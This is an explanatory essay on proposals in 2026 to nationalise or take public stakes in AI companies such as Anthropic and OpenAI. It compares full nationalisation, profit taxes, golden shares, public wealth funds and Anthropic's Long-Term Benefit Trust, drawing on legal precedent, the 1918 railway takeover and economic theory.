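# Public-interest trusts and public ownership as alternatives to nationalising AI companies

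## What nationalising an AI company would mean, and the alternatives

Nationalisation means that the state takes ownership and control of a company, by purchase or by law. In 2026 Americans on the left and the right began to debate nationalising the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence, chiefly OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Most current plans would give the public some of the profits, or some say over decisions, without the state taking the companies over. Judging these plans requires knowing what full nationalisation would involve and what it would cost.

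### Income and control

A company divides its ownership into shares. Each share entitles its holder to part of any profit the company pays out, and to part of the price if someone buys the whole company. Most shares also carry a vote, which shareholders use mainly to elect the board of directors, a small group that appoints and dismisses the chief executive and approves the largest decisions.

Directors of an ordinary US company work for the shareholders' financial benefit. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance profit with a stated public purpose. Anthropic is one, and according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), its purpose is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ...". In a trust, a trustee holds property or powers and must use them for someone else or for a stated purpose.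 A trustee who holds shares can vote them but cannot keep the dividends.

Owning a share combines income and control, which can be legally separated. The US government has recently acquired some of each. In August 2025 it took 9.9 per cent of the chipmaker Intel, and by June 2026, by a Reuters columnist's calculation, that $10 billion holding had grown to $50 billion. The Intel stake is mostly a claim on income. In U.S. Steel the government holds a golden share, a special class of share that lets it veto listed decisions, such as moving the company abroad or cutting planned investment, without owning much of the company. According to *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, the government has already used the share to keep open an unprofitable plant in Illinois.

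Nationalisation takes the income and the control together, and takes all of both.

### Legal power and price

A president who wanted to nationalise Anthropic would first need the legal power to take it. In 1952 Harry Truman ordered the seizure of the country's steel mills without a statute authorising it, and the Supreme Court ruled the seizure unlawful. The Intel and U.S. Steel deals avoided that problem because the companies agreed to them, perhaps under duress. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* identifies two further limits. The government can buy shares only with money Congress has appropriated, and under a 1945 law an agency may acquire a corporation to act as its agency only where a statute specifically authorises it. In practice, nationalising an unwilling company would therefore require an Act of Congress.

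Some advocates hope to bypass Congress by using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Act against Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, set out the government's powers under the Act. The government can require companies to fill its orders first, which is routine. It can also claim the power to make a company accept new contracts and to allocate goods and services, though it has hardly used the allocation power since the Korean War. It is doubtful that the government could force Anthropic to retrain Claude. All of these powers concern what a company sells and to whom, and none transfers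 shares to the government. The part of the Act that let the president requisition property lapsed in 1953.

The US government would also have to pay for any AI company it nationalised. The Fifth Amendment bars it from taking private property for public use without "just compensation", which courts usually measure by market value. The "public use" test is easy to pass, since the Supreme Court accepted economic development as a public use in *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), but the companies would certainly contest the amount. Elon Musk's xAI has already called a Californian disclosure rule an uncompensated taking, as Lawfare reported. A federal court refused to suspend the rule in March 2026, and xAI appealed.

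Buying all of Anthropic at the price of its November 2026 share offering would cost a government around $1.5 trillion, about eighteen times what the offering raised. The company sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised about $81.3 billion, the largest stock-market debut on record. Chong reports in *‘IPO and beyond’* that the shares closed the first day up 17.1 per cent, so a government that paid the closing price would have owed roughly $250 billion more. If the Treasury borrowed $1.5 trillion at 4 per cent (an assumed rate), the interest would come to $60 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $81 billion a year in October, before the costs of staff and computing.

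The state would own a company worth what it had paid, so those sums are not simply a loss. But paying full price is a poor way to share out the wealth from AI. A share price already includes the profits that investors expect, so the public gains financially only if AI proves more lucrative than the market thought. If it proves less lucrative, taxpayers bear the loss. A government that wants to redistribute wealth as well as gain control would have to pay less than the market price, and much of the debate in 2026 has been about whether that is legal or fair.

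The government would also have to run the company it had bought. The physical assets would be the easy part, though Anthropic rents much of its computing from Amazon and Google, whose parent companies together own close to 30 per cent of its shares. A model loses most of its commercial value within months, when a newer one appears. The state would therefore mainly be buying the ability of a few thousand people to make the next model, and those people could resign.

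### The railways, 1917 to 1920

The United States took over its railways in 1917 and later gave them back. War freight had jammed the lines that autumn, and by early November more than 180,000 loaded cars stood at the East Coast ports. The railway companies had tried to pool their equipment voluntarily, but antitrust law hindered them. On 26 December President Woodrow Wilson took possession of the railways under an army appropriations act of 1916, and his Treasury secretary, William McAdoo, became their director general. *U.S. Government Seizes Railroads* puts the system at some 360,000 miles of track and more than two million workers.

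According to Financial History (2024), McAdoo filled the regional and district posts with experienced railway managers rather than civil servants, and told them to forget their old companies for the duration. They pooled cars, shared terminals, and ignored shippers' preferred routes where others were quicker.

Three months later, the Federal Control Act (U.S. Congress, 1918) let the president pay each railway a yearly sum of up to its average operating income over the three years to June 1917. The government kept any income above that sum. Congress put $500 million into a fund to cover costs and shortfalls, and sent disputes to panels of three referees and then to the Court of Claims. It ordered the return of the railways within 21 months of peace and declared the Act emergency legislation that set no policy for the future.

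The railways' owners kept their title and received a fixed rent, while the state took control and bore the income risk. A railway historian quoted in Burns's *United States Railroad Administration (USRA)* says the industry "was rented, not nationalized". Freight rates rose by 25 per cent in the South and West and by 40 per cent in the East. The railways carried only about 1.8 per cent more freight in 1918 than in 1917, though with fewer train-miles. McAdoo and his successor both asked for five more years of federal control, but Congress refused. The companies got their railways back on 1 March 1920, with a guaranteed profit for the first six months. Martorelli (2024) judges the experiment "reasonably successful, but nonetheless controversial". The government did not repeat it in the Second World War.

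Two features of the 1918 precedent transfer badly to AI. The first is the formula, which based rent on average income over three years. Anthropic was only on course for its first profitable quarter in mid-2026, so its average would be negative and the formula would give no rent for a company worth $1.5 trillion. Congress foresaw this problem on a smaller scale and let the president agree different terms where "undeveloped or abnormal conditions" made past earnings a plainly unfair basis, an exception every AI company would claim. The second is that railway managers in 1918 could hardly leave for a competitor, because McAdoo ran the competitors too. AI researchers could leave unless the government took over every laboratory at once, and even then they could move to laboratories abroad.

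### The case for nationalising

The bluntest advocate of nationalisation is the journalist Spencer Ackerman. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), a column for the news site Zeteo, he calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few untrustworthy billionaires. His evidence comes largely from the industry. Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, had put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and Jacob Coxon had quit Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Ackerman also attacks a bill Anthropic had drafted, which would let regulators block a model that might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. He reads this as permission to kill up to 50 people. That is unfair, since a threshold for one federal power does not legalise the harm below it, but his larger question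 of why a private company should propose the threshold still stands.

Many readers took the column for a bailout plan. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, replied that the owners "should get nothing, and consider themselves lucky to get it", and that the issue is sovereignty. He names the Defense Production Act as the legal means. His earlier essay in Forever Wars, *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, is more careful, conceding that the Act may not allow outright nationalisation. It suggests restoring the lapsed power of requisition, setting contract prices just short of confiscation, and enlarging the Supreme Court if necessary. The plan depends on courts that would set aside both the 1952 steel ruling and the compensation clause, so it fails on law as a programme for the present. But the essay is right that executives weaken their claim to hold their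 product as ordinary private property when they call it vital to national security in order to win public money.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders instead propose nationalisation as a response to commercial failure. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) observe that models are costly to train and soon obsolete, that the best ones are similar, and that open competitors a few months behind give theirs away. If investors decide there is no profit in this, the companies will collapse, though hundreds of millions of people still find the products useful. Schneier and Sanders argue that the state should then take the companies over. Research would go to something like the national laboratories, under Congress, and computing would become a local or regional utility, like water. Investors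 and executives would get no payout, and researchers would get civil-service pay.

This version solves the compensation problem, because a failed company costs little. It also has precedents in the government's purchases of a majority of the failing Continental Illinois bank in 1984 and of stakes in General Motors and several banks in 2008 and 2009, all of which were meant to be temporary. But staff would still be asked to take a large pay cut, and the failure this version depends on has not happened. Three months after the essay appeared, investors put a record sum into Anthropic.

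### The objections

Critics of nationalisation usually argue first that it would harm innovation. The R Street Institute holds that officials would pick the winning firms and techniques, and that firms would compete for political favour. Its best evidence is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set US airline routes and fares and grew so close to the airlines that its chairman, the economist Alfred Kahn, helped to abolish it. The example is a fair warning, but it concerns regulation of private companies, so it counts at least as heavily against some of the alternatives to nationalisation.

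A government that owned an AI company would also be its customer and regulator. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) raises this conflict of interest for small public stakes, where an official might hesitate to investigate a company whose shares the state holds. Full ownership makes the conflict worse, because no outside owner remains to object. In the February dispute, Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms because it was a private company with its own policies. The department then labelled it a supply-chain risk, as the blogger jhallard recounts in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, but the refusal stood. If Anthropic had been nationalised, nobody could have refused. For anyone who fears that AI will be used for surveillance, losing that ability to refuse matters more than the economics.

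Libertarians also reject the moral argument, made by Sanders and others, that the public has a claim on AI because companies trained it on everybody's writing. Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026) answers that "influence does not create ownership". It also notes that in the 2010s serious people thought Facebook's dominance was permanent, until its young users drifted elsewhere. A state that buys a company at the peak of such a market bears the loss if the company's value then falls.

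Control does not strictly require ownership either. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes how a government project could monopolise the computing power that the largest models need, which would effectively ban rival efforts without nationalising the companies. This gives the cautious a cheaper route to public control, but it also means that keeping the companies private does not by itself keep the state out.

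### Arrangements short of nationalisation

Five alternatives come up often. With a trust, trustees hold special-class shares that elect some or all of the directors, so that people without a financial interest in the company choose them. Anthropic has such a trust. Under foundation ownership, a non-profit foundation with no owners of its own controls the company, as the OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI. Both arrangements change who controls the company but can leave most of the income with investors.

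A public wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund that holds assets for citizens, mainly to earn income. Singapore's GIC, for example, invested more than $4.5 billion in Anthropic, and its stake was worth about $15 billion at the offer price. A public AI provider is a publicly owned body that builds or runs models alongside the private companies, which keep their shares, boards and profits. Schneier and Sanders cite Switzerland, Spain and Singapore as countries that already have public AI laboratories. Under utility regulation, a company stays privately owned but the government sets its prices, service duties and allowed profit, as American states do with electricity suppliers.

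### From April to November 2026

The companies did much to start the argument. On 6 April OpenAI published policy ideas that included a public wealth fund with a stake for every citizen, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) reported. OpenAI conceded in the same document that the gains might concentrate in a few firms like itself. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already been privately proposing a government shareholding to officials.

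The idea entered electoral politics in June. On 1 June Anthropic (2026) announced that it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. The next day Senator Bernie Sanders, a socialist from Vermont, announced a bill to take half the stock of the largest AI companies for a public fund. By 5 June President Trump was telling reporters that government stakes would make Americans partners in the AI revolution, and his former AI adviser, David Sacks, was warning of a slide towards fusing company and state. In *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, Lichtenberg (2026) noted that OpenAI had projected losses of $44 billion between 2023 and 2029 in its own documents, so a public stake bought with cash might amount to a bailout.

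Reports emerged in July that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 per cent of its shares. Schneier and Sanders made their conditional case on 23 August. In September, Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the heads of several other technology companies signed an AI accord with Trump that relied on voluntary measures such as safety audits. Ackerman's column followed on 30 October, and Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November.

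Late in the month, after the listing, Trump raised the idea of a federal stake in the chipmaker Nvidia. Democrats take control of Congress in 2027 and want to regulate the industry, but Trump has bristled at anything that might slow it, as AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports. A statute to buy or seize an AI company would need his signature or enough votes to override his veto.

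## Deciding what a public stake is for

A public stake means shares in a company that a government body, fund or trust holds for the public. By the summer of 2026 Bernie Sanders, Donald Trump and OpenAI had all supported one in the AI companies, but they meant very different things. Sanders's bill would take half the shares of the largest companies, including the voting rights. Under the scheme that OpenAI and the Trump administration were discussing, companies would donate a small holding, which Fortune (2026), citing industry sources, put at 1 to 5 per cent. It is hard to judge either figure without knowing what the shares are for.

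Advocates of a public stake usually want one or more of the following: income for citizens, a say over safety and the release of new models, fair access at fair prices, and power that remains widely distributed. Governments can already pursue most of these aims through taxes, rules and contracts, so a designer should ask what owning shares would add in each case.

### What each aim needs

Raising income is the purpose that least requires a public stake, because a government can instead tax profits, the electricity that data centres use, or the volume of text that models process. Governments may well need new revenue. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, expect AI to reduce the demand for human labour, so that the main burden of taxation will have to move off wages. But a small stake would replace little of the revenue from taxing wages. GeekWire (2026) valued the 5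 per cent of OpenAI under discussion at about $42.6 billion. A fund that paid out 5 per cent of that each year would give each of some 340 million Americans about $6 a year.

If a public stake is meant to provide income, the government must also decide when people should get it. In the economic model of *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), paying tax proceeds straight to households produces the lowest inequality but no public savings, while saving them in a public fund reduces inequality less in the near term. A government can make this choice as easily with tax revenue as with income from shares.

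Legislatures can do a good deal for safety through rules that ban a use, require a test or make companies report accidents. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists paying for AI oversight among the purposes of a tax on the industry. But rules are less useful for decisions that legislators did not foresee.

Contracts are a good way to secure fair access, because they can easily specify a price or a quantity. Malaysia already attaches conditions to foreign AI investment. Lowyat.NET (2026) reports in *PM: Govt Exploring AI Wealth Fund For Malaysians* that Google, as part of its $15 billion project there, has committed to spend 600 million ringgit on water supply and is expected to train 1,000 Malaysians in AI. The water commitment is easy to check. Shares would give Malaysia no right to cheaper service, and a shareholder gains when prices rise.

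Keeping power dispersed is the aim that public ownership can most easily damage. A fund that owned half of every large AI company would be the largest owner of each competitor. Ilya Somin, a law professor, asks in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) whether progressives want the likes of Trump running the industry. Wilkins and Tucker, in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (2026), start from the opposite worry, that a handful of companies will remake work and public debate while the public has no real say. Both worries are reasonable. Competition law, or a public provider that offers customers an alternative, addresses the companies' power without adding to the government's.

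Nathan Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, propose using taxes to raise money and, separately, publicly run models to pressure private companies to behave well.

### Where contracts run out

The most serious case for ownership concerns safety, and it rests on a theory from economics. In *The Proper Scope of Government*, Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) asked when a government should provide a service itself and when it should pay a private firm. If a contract could cover every eventuality, the choice would not matter, because the government could demand the same things of a civil servant or a contractor. But real contracts leave gaps, and the asset's owner decides what happens in them.

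In their model, a single manager runs a facility such as a prison. The manager can put effort into cutting costs, which also lowers quality, or into improving quality. The government can see the results but could not prove them in court, so no contract can reward or forbid them. A private manager who owns the facility can cut costs without asking and keep the whole saving, but must bargain with the government to earn anything from a quality improvement, and the two split the gain equally. A public manager needs the government's permission for either change. The government can also replace a public manager and still keep part of the gain from an idea, so the manager bargains only over the remaining fraction, λ, and gets half of it.

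One more dollar's worth of effort put into cutting costs saves c′ in money and reduces quality by b′. The same effort put into quality adds q′ in value. Managers stop adding effort when the last dollar's worth returns exactly a dollar to them.

| | Cost-cutting stops when | Quality improvement stops when |
|---|---|---|
| Best for society | c′ − b′ = 1 | q′ = 1 |
| Private owner | c′ = 1 | q′ ÷ 2 = 1 |
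| State owner | (λ ÷ 2) × (c′ − b′) = 1 | (λ ÷ 2) × q′ = 1 |

The private owner's row omits the quality loss, b′. Suppose a laboratory could save $10 million by ending the tests on a new model early, at an expected cost to the public of $9 million. A private owner would gain $10 million. A state employee with λ at one half would get a quarter of the $1 million net gain, or $250,000, and may not bother to end the tests early. Hart and colleagues assume that the saving always exceeds the damage. With a dangerous model, the damage could be many times the saving, which makes the case for public control stronger than in their examples.

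"The Proper Scope of Government" tests the idea on prisons, though by its own account the evidence is thin. Over fifteen months, a private prison in Tennessee reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, compared with 21 and 51 at two state prisons, though the three may have counted differently. The contract for a private detention centre in New Jersey specified what kinds of guard to hire, and the company met those terms by hiring people who had guarded goods in warehouses. When a riot broke out in 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone.

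The depth of safety testing is also hard to specify. A law can list the tests a laboratory must run and the scores that count as failure. It can hardly specify how hard testers should try to make a model misbehave, whether they should spend a month on one odd result, or when an uneasy manager should delay a release. A company can satisfy the list with a tired team and a short deadline. Replacing the contract with regulation does not solve this problem because, as Hart and colleagues point out, a regulation is itself an incomplete contract. Price caps have the same weakness, and Hart and colleagues cite a discussion of whether British Telecom's quality fell after privatisation. A regulator who can refuse a release on judgement is better placed than one with a checklist, since that discretion is part of the owner's power.

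Public ownership can also let a government act sooner. Hart and colleagues give the example of the armed forces. A government can dismiss a general it suspects of treason, but with a private army it would have to wait for a clear breach of contract, and by then it might be too late. A government relying on a contract with an AI company could face the same problem if a model became dangerous on the day of its release.

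Cost and innovation, by contrast, favour private ownership. Hart and colleagues prefer private weapons makers because a buyer can write down how a weapon must perform and because better designs matter enormously. Much of an AI model's ability can be specified in the same way, since a customer can check whether the code it writes runs. But in their model, the private advantage in improving quality comes from the ease of replacing public employees, and it disappears when they cannot be replaced (λ = 1). Leading AI researchers are very hard to replace, so this advantage might be smaller in AI than in most industries, if the state could persuade them to stay.

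The theory therefore supports public control over testing and release, with private owners left to build the models. It does not support a public shareholding, because a 5 per cent owner has no say in the decisions that contracts leave open, and a government could control many of them through a veto without owning shares. The main model also assumes a government that wants only the public good. When the three economists drop this assumption, they find that corrupt politicians privatise too much, because a private owner can afford a bigger bribe, and politicians who use public jobs to win votes privatise too little.

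### The claim from collective knowledge

Some advocates argue that the public is owed shares in AI companies regardless of how it would use them. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, a June 2026 New York Times article, Sanders argued that the wealth from AI should benefit everybody because companies built the technology from everybody's books, songs, code and conversations, mostly without permission or payment. He compared this stock of knowledge with Norway's oil, which paid for a national fund now worth more than $2 trillion.

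This argument mixes two different claims. If companies stole particular people's work, they owe those people. But if human knowledge is a common resource, much as American law treats some waters under the public trust doctrine, everyone has a claim, including people who never wrote anything.

Somin argues in The Volokh Conspiracy that the remedy for the alleged theft is a lawsuit for damages, and that a federal fund would pass any illegal profit to the government while the wronged authors got nothing. This is persuasive for a novelist with a registered copyright. But Bearer-Friend and Polcz, in *Sharing the Algorithm*, the 2025 law article behind Sanders's bill, observe that most of the copyrighted material used in training came from ordinary users of sites like Reddit, GitHub and YouTube. Those people registered nothing, and nobody can work out what each contributed, so a payment to society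 as a whole may be the nearest thing to redress. Payment in shares has a precedent. In 2025 a court approved a settlement that gave a 23 per cent stake in Clearview AI to people whose data the company had used.

That is the best version of the claim, but it applies well beyond the United States, because people in other countries wrote much of the internet. By Sanders's reasoning, Malaysians have as good a claim on OpenAI as Americans do. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, has agreed in principle with Sanders's idea and asked ministries to study a fund for Malaysians.

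The common-resource claim is weaker. Training a model on a book does not use the book up, as burning oil does, and Norway controlled its seabed before any company drilled there. Reason argues that "Use does not equal debt", and Somin adds that houses, cars and refrigerators also embody old knowledge, so the argument would justify taking almost anything. This is a sound objection to a special right to AI shares. It does not apply to taxation, because every business draws on shared knowledge and governments tax the profits of nearly all of them. It also does not show that use never creates a debt, since copying sometimes does, which is the issue in the pending lawsuits.

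Even if the claim were sound, it would not settle what form the payment should take. A person whose photograph a magazine prints without permission can ask for money, but not for a seat on the board. The argument does not justify a stake of 50 per cent rather than 5, or shares rather than cash. At most it supports the income aim, and control needs a separate argument.

### A profit tax against a stake

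Suppose a company earns nothing for five years and then $100 billion a year permanently, after ordinary corporation tax. The government can have either an extra 5 per cent tax on that profit or 5 per cent of the shares for free. If neither option affects private investment and future money is discounted at 10 per cent a year, both are worth about $31 billion today. They differ in how the money arrives and what can go wrong.

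| | Extra 5 per cent profit tax | 5 per cent stake |
|---|---|---|
| Years 1 to 5 | Nothing | No dividends, but the fund can sell shares |
| From year 6 | $5 billion a year | $5 billion a year if the company pays out all its profit |
| The company books a fifth of its profit beyond the tax's reach | $4 billion a year | Still $5 billion |
| The company issues 25 per cent more shares before year 6 | Still $5 billion | $4 billion a year |
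| Profits never come | Nothing | Nothing, and no loss unless the state bought the shares |
| Votes | None | 5 per cent at most |

A stake's clearest advantage is that it can raise money sooner than a tax. A tax brings in nothing while a company makes losses, and often nothing for some time afterwards, because companies can deduct past losses from later profits. If the company in this example had lost $10 billion in each of its first five years, it could deduct $50 billion in year 6, and the new tax would raise $2.5 billion that year instead of $5 billion. A government that owns shares can sell them on the first day, but doing so reduces its later income. In *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, Avi-Yonah (2026) makes this his first objection to the Sanders plan, arguing that AI companies do not typically pay dividends, so a government that wants money must keep selling shares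 and may eventually run out.

Shares also make tax avoidance harder. In *Trump Has the Grain of a Good Idea with His Intel Extortion*, Baker notes that the US corporate tax rate is 21 per cent but the government collects less than 17 per cent of profits. An extra 5 per cent tax with the same proportional shortfall would raise about $4 billion a year here. Baker would replace the corporate tax with non-voting government shares, in proportion to the tax rate, that receive the same dividends and buybacks as other shares. A company could then cheat the government only by cheating its other shareholders too.

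A stake is vulnerable to dilution, the fall in existing owners' percentage when a company issues new shares. A company that earns nothing for five years will almost certainly issue some to survive, while a tax would still fall on the whole profit. Congress can also raise a tax rate if profits prove enormous, whereas taking more shares would mean another fight over compensation. Neither option gives the government control, since 5 per cent of the votes will not stop a release that the other owners want. If the government only wants income, a tax it can enforce is simpler, but a stake makes more sense where tax avoidance is widespread or the money has to come early.

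### What an unclear aim does to a design

Sanders's bill tries to serve nearly all the aims at once. According to the summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, seven commissioners would run a fund worth some $7 trillion and have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The summary does not rank these goals. The fund would also pay out 5 per cent of its value every year, about $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 a person.

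Suppose the commissioners think a new model needs six more months of testing, and that the delay would cut the fund's value by a tenth, or $700 billion, and everyone's yearly payment by about $100. Some commissioners could vote for the delay to protect public safety and others against it to protect the fund's solvency, and both would be doing their duty. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, promises the public both the ability to slow AI down and payments that grow with the companies. It adds that the companies would bear any fall in value. But households that had come to rely on the payments would bear some of it too.

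The payout also reduces the fund's control. If the companies paid no dividends, the fund would have to sell a twentieth of its holding each year, which would cut its stake from 50 per cent to 47.5 per cent after one year and to less than 30 per cent after ten. The first year's sales would be more than four times the $81.3 billion Anthropic raised when it listed in November 2026. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, write that a fund this large could sell shares regularly without losing influence. That might be true for a few years, but hardly under a permanent 5 per cent payout.

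A designer with only one aim could choose a much simpler arrangement. If the aim is income, the fund could hold non-voting shares, or no AI shares at all, and nobody would expect it to police the companies. If the aim is safety, Avi-Yonah prefers a golden share, which requires almost no investment, so its holder has little to gain from a rising share price.

The government's Intel stake shows the same confusion on a smaller scale. Wilkins and Tucker report that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, defended it as a way to protect national security and get taxpayers a better return. Fortune (2026) adds that income from such holdings goes back to the government without being set aside for a particular use. An official seeking a return might reasonably have sold some of the shares once they had risen fivefold, while one worried about the supply of chips would have kept them all and asked for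 more voting rights.

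## Putting control of the company in a trust

A government that holds shares for income has a reason to welcome a risky launch that may raise the share price, while trustees with no claim on the profits do not. Anthropic has relied partly on such trustees since 2023, when it gave a special class of share to the Long-Term Benefit Trust as part of a funding round. This did not require anyone to buy the company for $1.5 trillion. Investors kept their claim on its profits and gained the right to elect a director in the same round.

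### How one share controls a board

A company's charter can create classes of shares with different rights. Anthropic's charter created Class T stock, which carries the right to elect and remove some of the directors and little else. The trust holds this stock and acts through the directors it elects.

Anthropic gave its trust a share in the company rather than setting up a simpler advisory committee. It explained in 2023 that it did so because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, so corporate law steers directors towards the stockholders' financial interest. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can weigh the public's interest too, but that status gives the public no way to make them do so. The company therefore made the trust "a different kind of stockholder".

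The prospectus for the share offering, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes five classes of share.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors, and generally nothing else | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1 per cent of the vote on general matters, including the election of the other directors | None |
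| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few listed matters | None |
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | The remaining 49.9 per cent of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |

Like the trust's share, the founders' share separates control from income, but it gives control to the people who already run the company. Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use it, so any four of them decide, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, adds that new issues of stock cannot dilute its voting power, and that if the founders fail to form a majority, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. By the figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the founders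 own about 1.7 billion Class A shares, roughly a tenth of the company. They have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, after which they would own about 2 per cent of Anthropic and still cast 50.1 per cent of the votes.

New issues of stock do not weaken Class T either, because its power is set by board seats, not by a percentage of votes. The prospectus gives the trust a majority of the "authorized" seats, which is currently four out of seven. If the charter had specified "four directors" instead, the company could have put the trust in a minority by enlarging the board to nine.

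The trust has no vote on general matters, but the directors it elects can block many of them. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, generally requires a board to approve a merger or a charter change before the shareholders vote on it. If the trust-elected directors voted together, they and the founders could therefore each block a sale of the company that the other wanted.

Suppose a new model is ready in March, the chief executive wants to sell it at once, and the trustees think it needs three more months of tests. The trustees cannot order a delay. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that they cannot dismiss the chief executive either. They can put their case to the four directors they elected. If all four agree, the board votes four to three for the delay, and it can dismiss a chief executive who ignores the vote. If one of the four sides with management, the delay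 fails, and the trustees must accept that or replace the director. Replacement could take days if they have a candidate ready, or months if not.

### Ordinary trusts and purpose trusts

In an ordinary trust, the trustee looks after property for particular people. A grandmother might leave shares to a trustee for the benefit of her two grandchildren. If the trustee sells the shares cheaply to a friend, the grandchildren can sue.

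The trustees of a purpose trust must pursue a stated aim rather than serve named beneficiaries. For a long time, courts refused to uphold most such trusts because nobody could ask a judge to enforce them. Charitable trusts were the main exception, since a public official could enforce them on the public's behalf. A Delaware statute now allows purpose trusts and lets the trust agreement name the people who may enforce them.

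| Kind of trust | Whom or what the trustees serve | Who can take them to court |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trust | Named people | Those people |
| Charitable trust | The public, or part of it | Usually the state's attorney general |
| Delaware purpose trust | A stated purpose | The people the trust agreement names |

Anthropic's trust is a Delaware purpose trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describes its terms in more detail than the company did. It was written by a Yale law professor and two lawyers who drafted the trust as the company's outside counsel, so they have an interest in the trust's reputation.

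### Purpose

The trust's purpose matches the company's. Trustees must make sure that Anthropic combines profit with its public-benefit mission and the interests of the people its conduct affects. Trustees who blocked every launch, whatever the cost to investors, would neglect part of their duty.

As in Sanders's bill, the goals are not ranked, so trustees could say they were balancing them whether they approved a hurried release or blocked it. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* reports that experts think the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell, told the outlet that the real test would come when that benefit became costly.

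A broad purpose does give directors more room to refuse a takeover. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. The directors of an ordinary company could hardly refuse an offer far above their advisers' valuation, even if they believed the buyer would harm public debate, but directors of a public benefit corporation may weigh that harm.

A drafter who cares most about safety could keep the broad purpose and add a ranking, such as putting the prevention of mass casualties ahead of profit when the two conflict. That would give courts and trustees a standard for judging decisions. A purpose limited to preventing mass casualties would be even easier to enforce, but it would give trustees no basis for acting on surveillance or job losses.

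### Powers

Anthropic phased in the trust's power to elect directors. At first the trust could elect one director out of five, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised set amounts of money. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years. The company reasoned that a young firm works best with few people to consult, and that outside checks matter more once its products affect more people. A gradual start would also let it correct mistakes in an untried structure.

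The trust was slow to use its power to appoint directors. A commenter on a 2024 LessWrong post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, reckoned that Anthropic had already raised enough money to entitle the trust to three of the five board seats. The trust's appointees became a majority only in April 2026, more than a year before the company's four-year deadline but about two years after the trustees had probably gained the right to a majority. The delay may have been a sensible search for good directors, but it also left the founders and investors with a majority while the company grew from a start-up into one of the most valuable businesses in the world.

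Class T also entitles the trust to advance notice of some actions. According to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), these include the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the shares. Notice is weaker than a veto because the trustees must persuade their directors to stop a plan, so the notice period has to be long enough for a board meeting and, if necessary, the election of a new director.

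### Choosing the trustees

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. They included Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, and Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center to study how to keep AI systems doing what people intend. Trustees serve one-year terms and now choose their own successors, after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. When Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, it said that the trustees have no equity in the company.

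Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, was the only one of the first five trustees still serving in October 2026. The other trustees then were Bernanke, Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. One seat was empty. Before Stubbs joined, Ewan Kingston, who teaches business ethics, noted on an online forum that the trust had more expertise in foreign policy and economic disruption than in loss of control over AI, although Bernanke had endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on that danger. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who read the prospectus closely for his newsletter, thezvi, called the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

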